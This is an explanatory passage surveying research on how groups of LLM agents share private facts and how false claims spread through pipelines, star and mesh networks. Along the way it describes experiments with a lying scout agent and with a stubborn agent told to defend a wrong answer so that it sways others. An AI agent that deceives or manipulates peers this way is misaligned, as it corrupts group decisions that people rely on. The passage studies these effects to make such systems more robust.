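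People find it difficult to solve problems together when each of them has only some of the facts. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies from 25 years of research on such groups. The groups discussed much more of what everyone knew than of what only one member knew, and they found the right answer significantly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Part of the reason is simple probability. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a chance *q* of mentioning it. If *k* people know it, the chance that it comes up at least once is

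1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. The same calculation applies to AI agents. Repetition can then make the shared facts seem more important, and members who already agree have little reason to look for other facts.

### How groups of agents perform

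Li and colleagues' full test, HiddenBench, contains 65 problems. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated problem only if GPT-4.1 answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share of them. Low scores before discussion therefore result from how the problems were selected, which did not take into account how well agents would do after talking.

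The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, running each problem ten times. The agents took turns speaking and were not told that their facts differed. After the discussion, 30.1% of the agents on average chose the right option, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best groups, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with about 98% for a single agent running the same model with all the facts. Groups running on GPT-5 Nano did no better after talking than before. A model's ability to solve the problems alone did not reliably predict how well a group of its copies would do.

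Li and colleagues also gave three of the problems to 24 groups of four people, who chatted online for up to 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The people were worse than GPT-4.1 at solving the problems when given every fact, but better at solving them through discussion. Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and just under a third of it for the agents. The comparison covers only three problems and one old model, but it suggests that being better at reasoning does not always mean being better at pooling facts.

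Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. The fall may be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. Every result was far below 73.3%. Instructions helped somewhat more, raising accuracy to 36.7% when agents were told that they might hold different information and to 46.7% when they were told to share everything they knew.

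Discussion also helped larger groups less. It raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and 25.0 points in groups of four, but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. The decline was uneven (groups of six did better than groups of five), and most group sizes had only five to seven problems each. Larger groups also had a harder task, because each agent in the generated problems has one private fact and the group is supposed to need all of them. If each agent had an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, three agents would disclose everything 51% of the time and seven agents 21% of the time. Adding agents is therefore risky if each one holds a fact the decision requires.

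### Instructed dissent

A traditional remedy for early agreement is to appoint a critic. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a study of human teams, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. Li and colleagues tried the same approach with groups of four AI agents, instructing anywhere from zero to all four to argue against the others.

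One dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but with two dissenters it was only 34.2%. GPT-4.1 Mini did best when all four agents dissented. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the Gemini agents were already coordinating well and that the dissenter disrupted them.

Telling an agent to disagree gives it no new facts. Its disagreement may prompt the other agents to bring up evidence they had left out, or it may persuade them to reject a correct answer. A developer would have to test the effect for each model before relying on this instruction.

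### Why the fault lies in disclosure

A group might fail at a hidden profile because its members never mention the private facts, or because they hear those facts but reason badly. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues took 18 of the problems and changed how the facts reached the discussion. In one version, the software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarized after each round what the others had disclosed.

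One tested procedure separates sharing facts from deciding. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.037 | 0.173 |
| Discussion with a secretary | 0.241 | 0.713 |
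| Exchange, then decide | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| Forced disclosure | 0.926 | 0.982 |

Forced disclosure put the private facts into the conversation without making the agents better at reasoning. They ran on the same model, answered the same questions and used the same voting procedure, so their accuracy would have stayed low if they had been unable to combine the facts. The secretary's summaries helped GPT-4.1 much less, because a secretary can only repeat what an agent has already said.

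An agent has no easy way to tell which of its facts the others need. In the evacuation problem, Agent 1 starts with eight facts in random order, and nothing marks the river level as the one that only it has. To find out, it would have to consider that its colleagues might know less than it does, or ask them what else they know. Groups running on the best models sometimes did this. One agent remarked that a point about the dam was new to it. Weaker groups tended to agree on East Town before anyone had mentioned the private facts.

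People also seem to judge new facts in light of the option they already prefer, a problem GPT-4.1 largely avoided. In experiments, almost half of human groups would still have failed for this reason after exchanging every relevant fact. Forced disclosure would probably help a committee of people less than it helped these agents.

The results might be less dramatic outside this experiment. The 18 problems were unusually hard for groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.550 in ordinary discussion across all 65 problems but 0.173 on these, so a typical problem would leave less room for improvement. The standard prompt also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from volunteering facts. The exchange procedure, in turn, comes close to requiring full disclosure. Four agents who share up to two facts in each of two rounds can make 16 statements, and the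 evacuation problem contains only 11 facts. An agent in a real project may have read thousands of pages and would still have to judge which facts to pass on.

### Whether newer models still fail

In Anthropic's August 2026 tests, groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than random guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The facts that all the agents had in common misled these groups, and discussion did not correct the mistake.

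Anthropic found that stronger models did better, whereas Li and colleagues had found no reliable link between a model's strength and its success in groups. The studies used different models and problems, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. Mythos 5's results show that a model can become much better at pooling facts, but groups of Mythos 5 still did worse than a single copy that had all the facts.

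Models from other companies have similar trouble. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, in *Consilience*. Groups of its agents answered correctly 43.1% of the time when they simply took turns speaking, compared with 95.4% when every agent had all the facts.

Babu and colleagues then tested a way of steering the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The system uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points, and whether the group is settling too early. For this last measure, let *p* be the average probability that the agents give to the leading option, and *G* the amount of new evidence in the last message, on a scale from 0 to 1. Early in a discussion, if *p* is above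 0.70 and *G* is below 0.30, the warning score is

P = p(1 − G)

and otherwise it is 0. A group that is 90% confident after a message with almost no new evidence (*G* = 0.1) gets a score of 0.81.

A controller then chooses the next step. In the simplest version, it follows fixed rules. It asks an agent to challenge the leading answer when confidence is high but recent evidence is weak, to explain its view when agents disagree, and to give a new fact when they repeat themselves. Otherwise it asks for facts. It sends requests for a challenge or explanation to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least. The controller never sees the private facts and does not answer the question itself.

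| Condition | Average accuracy of 15 models on HiddenBench |
|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.083 |
| Agents take turns | 0.285 |
| Every agent has all the facts, with no discussion | 0.731 |
| Discussion steered by fixed rules | 0.843 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every problem under the fixed rules. Calling on quiet agents was the most important of the controller's four actions, and asking for new evidence was also important. Both actions get agents to share private facts, which supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis.

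Consilience also has a statistical check that tries out the possible actions and rejects those that score much worse than the best one. The check's guarantee covers only the method's own measure of progress, not the final answer. The runs reported in the table did not use the check, so the improvement seems to come from steering the conversation.

In some tests, agents had trouble using facts as well as sharing them. Babu and colleagues also generated a set of travel-planning problems, on which agents that had all the facts but did not talk averaged only 36.6%. Unsteered discussion reached 49.8% and the best controller 66.8%. In these problems, agents often overlooked facts that were already in their long contexts, and discussion helped them use those facts.

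Developers can also train models to share. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, had agents choose the best option from a table of ratings, with each agent seeing only part of it. They scored a message by how much it helped the listeners. If *Pᵢ* is the probability of the correct option given what agent *i* knows, the team's total surprisal is

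Φ = −(log₂ P₁ + log₂ P₂ + … + log₂ Pₙ)

and a message is worth as much as it reduces Φ. A rating that raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits, and one that everybody already knows is worth nothing. This reverses the usual pattern in group discussion, in which common facts get most of the attention. The agents could also earn rewards for asking useful questions.

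Training improved all three small models on seven unfamiliar tests, including HiddenBench. The trained agents also disclosed more of their private facts and more often used what their teammates told them.

### When to trust a private fact

Sharing a fact helps only if other agents are willing to act on it, but an agent that accepts everything will also accept falsehoods. Anthropic tested this danger in a separate experiment, where a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so it could identify the liar by noticing contradictions.

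As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. Yet Anthropic warns against making agents more suspicious across the board. More skepticism would help the listener discount an unreliable scout, but it would make a hidden profile harder to solve, because an agent there may need to believe one colleague over an apparent consensus.

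Contradictions between scouts exposed the liar, but when only one agent knows a fact, there may be no second report to compare it with. The facts a group most needs to hear are often harder to check than others. An agent can make them easier to check by sending its evidence with its conclusion. In the supplier example, if the researcher had sent the relevant lines of the inspection log along with "12%", the analyst could have noticed that 84 defective parts out of 400 is 21%.

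## How a wrong fact changes as it passes down a pipeline

If nobody catches a wrong fact at the first handoff in a pipeline (a chain of agents), later agents calculate with it, explain it and draw conclusions from it. The final text may no longer state the original claim, even though its conclusion still depends on it.

### From raw fact to approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar describe four states that an error passes through in a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. The supplier report goes through all four:

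| State | In the supplier report | What someone needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | "Defect rate: 12%" | One line of the inspection log |
| Derived figure | About 6,000 defective parts in an order of 50,000 | The log, and a calculation back from 6,000 to 12% |
| Narrative | A low defect rate given as a reason to renew | The log, and knowledge of which figures the argument depends on |
| Invisible | "The recommendation follows from the figures. Approved." | All of this, and a reason to reopen an approved report |

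If the writer shortened the draft to "quality is within contract limits", no number would be left to look up.

To measure how errors get through, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, across 140 questions about company filings. They changed dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. At each of the three handoffs, a simple program called a gate compared the numbers in an agent's output with reference figures. The "escape probability" at a handoff is the share of planted errors that the gate there failed to flag.

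| Handoff | Change of state | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Raw fact to derived figure | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | Derived figure to narrative | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | Narrative to invisible | 89.3% |

Singh and Pawar multiply these to get the chance that an error passes every gate:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The formula would be right if each rate covered only the errors that had passed the earlier gates. But the margins of error imply that all three rates are shares of the original 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. By direct count, at least one gate flagged 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice what the formula predicts. About 94% of the errors that got past the first gate also got past the other two, probably because all three gates match numbers in the same way.

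The 89.3% figure also makes the last handoff look worse than it was, because only about a quarter of the planted errors were still in the writer's draft in these runs. The third gate flagged 10.7% of the original total, which was roughly four in ten of those that remained. With gates, 16.2% of the errors reached the final report, compared with 60.7% without them. Even with no checking, nearly 40% of the wrong figures dropped out or changed along the way.

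Another of their experiments gives better evidence that errors become harder to see. GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, looked for suspicious claims at each stage of a pipeline without gates. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Some of this decline may come from later agents leaving figures out. The detection rate fell most when the analyst turned facts into calculations, and only slightly at the reviewer stage.

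Plausible errors were hard to spot even at the start of the pipeline. When four other models checked the researcher's output, they caught 71–98% of the altered percentages but only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts, which more often stayed within a believable range.

### When later agents repair errors

Errors can also shrink as they pass from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They split every answer into single claims and scored how poorly reference facts and a judging model supported each one. Then they matched each claim with the closest one in the next agent's answer to see what happened to it.

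| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| A true claim became distorted, unsupported or needlessly absent | 3.8% |
| The claim changed meaning | 1.6% |

In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score (from 0 to 1, lower is better) fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents removed some true details along with the false ones.

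Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. The average scores for each model match those for each position, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama may simply make fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test of all six orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last, so reading earlier answers does seem to help, though by less than the main result suggests.

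These agents had two advantages over the supplier team. They all saw the original question and every earlier answer, and the questions covered topics that models learn about in training. An agent can use what it already knows to correct a false statement about photosynthesis, but it can't work out one supplier's defect rate from general knowledge. Pipelines are most vulnerable to errors in facts that appear in only one document, and those are often the facts a company sets up a pipeline to find.

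### One false passage among honest agents

A false claim can compete directly with what a model knows. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave agents a short passage that supported a wrong answer to the question they were working on. No agent was trying to deceive the others, and nobody warned them that the passage might be false. A single agent that read it lost this much accuracy, in percentage points:

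| Model | Factual questions | Moral judgment | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.6 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 15.7 | 43.3 | 29.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.1 | 31.7 | 23.6 |

Irrelevant passages usually lowered scores by 6 points or less, so the harm came from the false content rather than the extra text. Rewriting the falsehood as a rumor, propaganda or clickbait made little difference.

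Becker and colleagues then had three agents debate after one, two or all three of them had read the passage. For comparison, they gave the passage to the same number of agents, had all three answer separately using the same model, and took the majority answer. This shows whether the debate helped or the well-informed agents merely outnumbered the others.

When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a simple vote. On moral judgment, debate was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than other agents that disagreed with the group, but it disagreed more often. The others adopted its answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

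Debate repaired some of the damage, but never all of it, when most of the agents had read the passage. For GLM and GPT-OSS, debate then beat a vote without debate by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote, and by up to 29 when it ended in consensus (in practice, the last speaker's answer). Debate also helped Llama on moral judgment, and on factual questions when all three agents were misinformed, but on common sense Llama did worse with debate than with the vote alone. After debating, three misinformed agents still scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had never seen the passage.

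The debates used only passages that judging models had confirmed as misleading, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less harm. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a correct passage produced 48–81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25–28% of the harm of giving it to all three. In a larger group, how far one agent's error spreads also depends on which agents are connected to each other.

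### How a guess arrives as a finding

A claim can become misleading when an agent passes it on without the doubt originally attached to it, even if the content stays the same. Suppose the researcher in the supplier team had inspected only 25 parts, found three defective, and written "3 of the 25 parts checked so far were defective, so the rate may be around 12%". A standard 95% confidence interval for that sample runs from about 4% to 30%, which includes rates far above the contract's limit of 15%. A summary with only "defect rate: 12%" reports the estimate correctly, but the analyst can no longer tell that it is too uncertain to show whether the rate is within the limit.

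Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured a similar loss. They wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarizes a conversation for another. Each conversation contained facts the next agent needed, along with phrases that limited their use, such as "not confirmed", "Alex told me this privately" or "for the coordinator only". With a 25-word cap on summaries, three models left out between 25% and 39% of the limiting phrases entirely, but never left out a needed fact. Longer summaries kept most of both.

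That study was about privacy, and its totals combine hedges with rules about who may see a fact, so they do not show how often agents dropped hedges alone. The pattern is still worrying for long pipelines, because agents lost many more of these limiting phrases when they passed summaries through three handoffs and could recall only part of what they had received.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether a model that recognizes a weak source passes its doubt on. It used 100 invented claims that each appeared on several web pages but went back to one poor source, such as an anonymous guess. Asked about the sources, GPT-4o correctly marked 97 of the 100 claims as weak. But after one handoff, when it had to answer from its own written summary without the pages, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established.

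Models newer than GPT-4o, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, presented none of the 100 claims as established when they read the pages themselves. Jiao and colleagues ran the handoff test only on four older OpenAI models, so it is unclear whether newer models also avoid presenting the claims as established when they write summaries.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that the usual handoff formats cause much of this. An agent that finds two options almost equally likely may write the same search query or database entry as an agent that is nearly certain. The receiver sees the choice but not how close it was, and a neatly completed form can make a guess look checked.

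Different roles can also drop different parts of a story. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog post about a commentator's own experiment, describes a simulated company in which five agents handled a customer's outage. The cause involved a decision to hold an approval. The finance agent mentioned only "release timing", the engineering agent then described a release sequence without mentioning the decision, and the operations agent moved the case to monitoring. The company's records ended up omitting the cause and showing a stopped timer that should have triggered a credit for the customer. All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round but kept to their account.

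A single agent given the same scenario did not drift in this way. According to the post, several earlier scenarios failed to produce the effect, including some where all the agents could see the same document. The example illustrates how such a failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

### Structured handoffs in hospitals

Hospitals face the same problem when one doctor hands patients over to another at the end of a shift. A program called I-PASS gives doctors a fixed list to work through. It covers illness severity, patient summary, action items, and situational awareness and contingency plans (what might go wrong and what to do about it). The last step is synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates what they have heard.

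In a 2014 study, Starmer and colleagues introduced the program at nine training programs for doctors in the United States and Canada and compared error rates before and after. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, a later study of the method. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that other changes at the hospitals contributed.

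Better handoffs do not always measurably improve results. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine quality measures had improved after 18 months, but the rates of readmission and several complications did not change significantly.

Getting doctors to keep using the format is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and others in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Compliance should be easier to get from agents, since software can reject a handoff with an empty field, but a completed field can still be wrong. I-PASS also requires the receiver to restate the message, which catches misunderstandings but not errors already in the message.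 If the analyst restated the researcher's message, it would still repeat "12%".

### What a handoff between agents should carry

Each kind of loss points to something that the sender should include. In the version of the supplier case with 25 parts, the researcher could write:

| Part of the handoff | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3 of 25 inspected parts were defective (12%) | A derived figure replacing the original fact |
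| Source | Inspection log, read directly by the researcher | A repeated guess passing for independent evidence |
| Confidence, with the reason | Low: the sample is small, and the true rate could be 4–30% | An estimate passing for a finding |
| What would overturn it | A larger sample with more than 15% defective | Later agents treating the question as closed |

The analyst should then attach this record to the figure of 6,000 defective parts, and the writer should attach it to the recommendation. Otherwise the source and the doubt would be lost after one handoff.

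In *LaunderBench*, labeling sources reduced how often models presented weak claims as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label for the source to its summary cut the number of these errors from 76 to 3. When a stronger model supplied correct labels, four cheaper models presented none of 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. The labels worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a machine-readable field. Asking for ordinary prose that explained the evidence also stopped the weak claims, but the models then accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported ones, because the prose introduced new doubts.

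The receiving models followed the labels without evaluating them. When a poor labeler marked weak claims as well supported, the receiving models presented 159 of the 164 claims as established. Labeling therefore makes the result depend on the labeler's accuracy. Each of these handoffs contained only one claim, whereas a real report may contain hundreds.

Even a crude expression of doubt can help. When all three agents in Becker and colleagues' debates had read a false passage, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. In Shi and colleagues' small experiments, every model was less overconfident when the earlier agent's output came with a signal of uncertainty. They argue that a single confidence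 score is not enough, because the receiver cannot use it to decide whether to search again, ask the user or try another tool.

Wording probably matters as well. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini revealed private information in 35 of 48 cases when told in the handoff to "use discretion", but in only 2 of 48 when told plainly that the information was confidential. If the same is true of expressing doubt, "treat with caution" would have little effect, and "do not use this figure until someone has inspected at least 200 parts" would have more.

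None of these experiments tested all four parts together, and none tested a statement of what would overturn a claim. Singh and Pawar did not try structured handoffs in their pipeline, so it is still unknown how this format affects a number that passes through calculation, narrative and review.

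## How the pattern of connections decides how far a false claim spreads

In a pipeline, a false claim can only move forward, but in a star or a mesh it can take several routes at once and return to an agent that has already rejected it. Researchers use two kinds of mathematical model to predict how the claim will spread. Contagion models treat it like an infection that an agent either has or doesn't have, while averaging models treat it as an opinion that agents hold with more or less confidence and adjust when they hear from others.

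### False claims as infections

Xie and colleagues follow a single false claim through a group, round by round. Agent *i* holds the claim at round *t* with probability sᵢ(t). Its upstream neighbors are the agents whose output it reads, and each neighbor that holds the claim has a chance β of passing it on in that round. An agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ, for example because it finds contrary evidence. The probability for the next round is

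sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first term is the chance that the agent had the claim and kept it. The rest is the chance that it did not have the claim and caught it from a neighbor. Neighbor *j* fails to pass the claim on with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t). Multiplying these probabilities together (the ∏ sign) gives the chance that every neighbor fails, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. If β is 0.37, an agent's chance of catching the claim in a round is 37% with one infected neighbor, 60% with two, and 84% with four.

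The formula assumes that the neighbors' attempts are independent. That is a simplification, because an agent that reads the same claim in four messages might take it as four confirmations, or might notice that all four go back to one source.

### When a small error grows

Early on, when hardly any agent holds the claim, the formula becomes much simpler. Nearly everyone is still free to catch it, and two neighbors rarely pass it on at once, so the chances roughly add up:

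sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β × (sum of sⱼ(t) over the agent's upstream neighbors)

Whether a false claim keeps spreading depends on how many routes the connections give it. The table A records who reads whom, with a 1 for each connection and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step. In a mesh of five agents, every route can continue to any of the four others, so ρ = 4. In a two-way star with four workers, a route at the hub can continue to any of the four workers, but a route at a worker can only return to the hub. The number of routes therefore grows fourfold every two steps, an average of twofold per step, so ρ = 2.

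In the long run, a small amount of adoption is multiplied each round by 1 − δ + βρ(A). It grows if that factor is above 1, which means

βρ(A) > δ

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ for networks of five agents:

| Network | ρ | β | δ | βρ | Share infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |

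The mesh and the star are far above the threshold. At these values, adoption would multiply by about 2.5 per round in the mesh and 2.3 in the star, until most agents had the claim and the approximation no longer held.

### Why the chain breaks the rule

The chain has a spectral radius of zero because its connections only go forward and end at the last agent. Under the condition, a false claim should not grow in the chain, but it reached 92% of the agents.

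The condition is about whether a claim can persist by circulating. In a one-way chain it cannot, since an agent that drops the claim will never hear it again from the agents after it, so the claim would eventually disappear. But with a δ of 0.005, an agent has an even chance of dropping the claim only after about 139 rounds. The experiment lasted five rounds, which was long enough for the claim to travel down the chain. If only the first agent starts with the claim, the full update rule gives a coverage of about 93% after four rounds, close to what Xie and colleagues observed.

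Companies mostly use chains for jobs that take a single pass, so the long run hardly matters. It is more useful to calculate the chance that the claim survives every handoff in that pass. With a β of 0.92, the claim would reach the fifth agent about 72% of the time (0.92⁴).

The condition doesn't help much in choosing between other designs either. Even two agents that read each other have a spectral radius of 1, so with a δ of 0.025 they would be above the threshold unless β were tiny. Looped networks differ in how quickly the claim spreads and where it starts.

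The estimates should also be read with caution. To get a clean signal, Xie and colleagues used a random codeword in place of a false claim, ran 20 trials per network, and counted an agent as infected only if its output contained the exact codeword. This measures copying, and an agent has no reason to reject a meaningless string, which may be why δ is so close to zero. When they fitted the model to false claims planted in real frameworks, δ was still no higher than 0.02, but the predicted coverage was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

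β also changed with the network. It was 0.92 in the chain, where an agent reads one other, and 0.37 in the mesh, where it reads four. If β measured only how easily an agent accepts a claim, the wiring should make no difference to it. Agents with more to read may simply be less likely to repeat any one message. The fit says little about the path the claim took, because the model started every agent at the same probability, equal to the share infected in the first round. It therefore shows that the model can reproduce the overall curve of adoption, which is a weaker result than predicting who catches the claim from whom.

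### Accidental errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested how an ordinary mistake spreads in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved into the instructions of the agent that started the work. The groups had three or four agents, and some included a reviewer or quality checker.

| Framework | Pattern | Agents holding the claim at the end |
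|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

The pattern of connections affected how fast the false claim spread more than how far. In the chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to nearly everyone once the hub had it, and in the meshes it reached the whole group within three messages. The reviewers did not reliably stop it, probably because, like the reviewer in the supplier example, they had nothing to check it against.

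These results overstate the danger of a typical mistake. Models give great weight to their instructions, so a false statement placed there is more likely to persist than one that comes from misreading a web page. The experiment shows what can happen once an agent firmly accepts a false claim, but not how often agents do so.

### Hub or worker

Where the claim started made a much bigger difference. In the two star frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted the error either with the manager at the hub or with one of the workers:

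| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

The contagion model explains only part of this gap. In a star with four workers, it predicts that a claim starting at the hub grows twice as fast at first as one starting at a worker, but the measured gap was six to ten times. With δ near zero, the model also predicts that a worker's error will eventually reach everyone, because the hub only has to adopt it once.

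So β cannot be the same for every connection. The hubs seem to have accepted claims from workers far less readily than workers accepted claims from the hub. This would make sense if workers treat a manager's message as an instruction, while managers treat a worker's message as a report to evaluate.

LangGraph's supervisor also calls on one worker at a time, which may explain part of the protection, since a worker with a false belief may get few chances to express it. If these teams had four agents, as in the main test, the worker's own adoption would count as 25%, so an average below that would mean that in many runs even the worker given the claim didn't end up using it. With only two frameworks, it is hard to tell how much of the protection came from the hub's judgment and how much from workers having few chances to speak.

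### Averaging, and an agent that never updates

An agent can also be partly convinced. In a model the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each member of a group repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around it.

Suppose three agents estimate the probability that the supplier is within its 15% limit. Two have read the inspection log and put the probability at 0. The third has only the wrong figure of 12%, and puts it at 1. Each gives equal weight to all three estimates, including its own. If all of them update, they meet at 1/3 after one round and stay there. If the third agent never updates, the other two follow

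x(t+1) = (1 + 2x(t)) / 3

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the two agents with the log | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Each round removes a third of the remaining distance to the false claim, so the two agents that had the facts end up certain of something false, even though they were the majority and neither gave the third agent extra weight. Trusting it less would only slow the process. If they gave it a weight of 1/10, their belief in the false claim would still reach 0.65 after ten rounds.

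In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen described a version in which people stay partly attached to their starting view. In the example, if the two informed agents keep a weight of 0.2 on their original estimate of 0 and put the rest on the average, they settle at 0.57. With a weight of 0.5, they settle at 0.25. A moderate attachment to their own evidence keeps them closer to the correct answer than to the false one, but the group never agrees.

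Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied this model to groups of AI agents. They showed that one agent that never changes its mind eventually persuades every agent connected to it, if all the others are fully open to persuasion. The stubborn agent needs no special reputation. Abedini explains in a press release about the work, idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), that such an agent keeps arguing through the ordinary channels and does not have to take control of the others or alter their instructions.

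If the other agents are somewhat stubborn too, the outcome depends on position. Let ψ be the weight that an ordinary agent's final view gives to what it hears, with the remainder going to its own starting view. From a hub, the stubborn agent's share of the group's average final opinion is

1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

where N is the number of agents and the 1/N is the stubborn agent itself. The formulas for a mesh and for a worker in a star always give smaller shares. The table applies them to six agents that weight their neighbors equally, with ψ set to 0.8 for illustration. The last column comes from experiments by Abedini and colleagues.

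| Position of the stubborn agent | Share of the outcome in theory | Correct agents that switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 83% | 65% |
| Member of a mesh | 54% | 33% |
| Worker in a star | 40% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared. In the experiments, groups of six agents discussed common-sense questions and choices between software tools for ten rounds. One agent in each group was told to defend a wrong answer throughout. The percentages are averages over six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The hub was the most influential position across the models.

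Adding agents helps in only some patterns. In a mesh whose members divide their attention equally, the stubborn agent's share falls toward zero as the mesh grows. But a stubborn hub keeps a share of about ψ however many workers the developer adds, because each worker still receives messages only from the hub.

After Abedini and colleagues adjusted the parameters to match the conversations, the equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the equations to the first rounds and predicted the last three. The predictions accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation.

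### Do agents really average?

Other experiments have found that agents often agree at the speed that averaging predicts but arrive somewhere else. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. In DeGroot's model, a property of the network called the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, sets how much of a disagreement survives each round. The time for disagreement to halve should be

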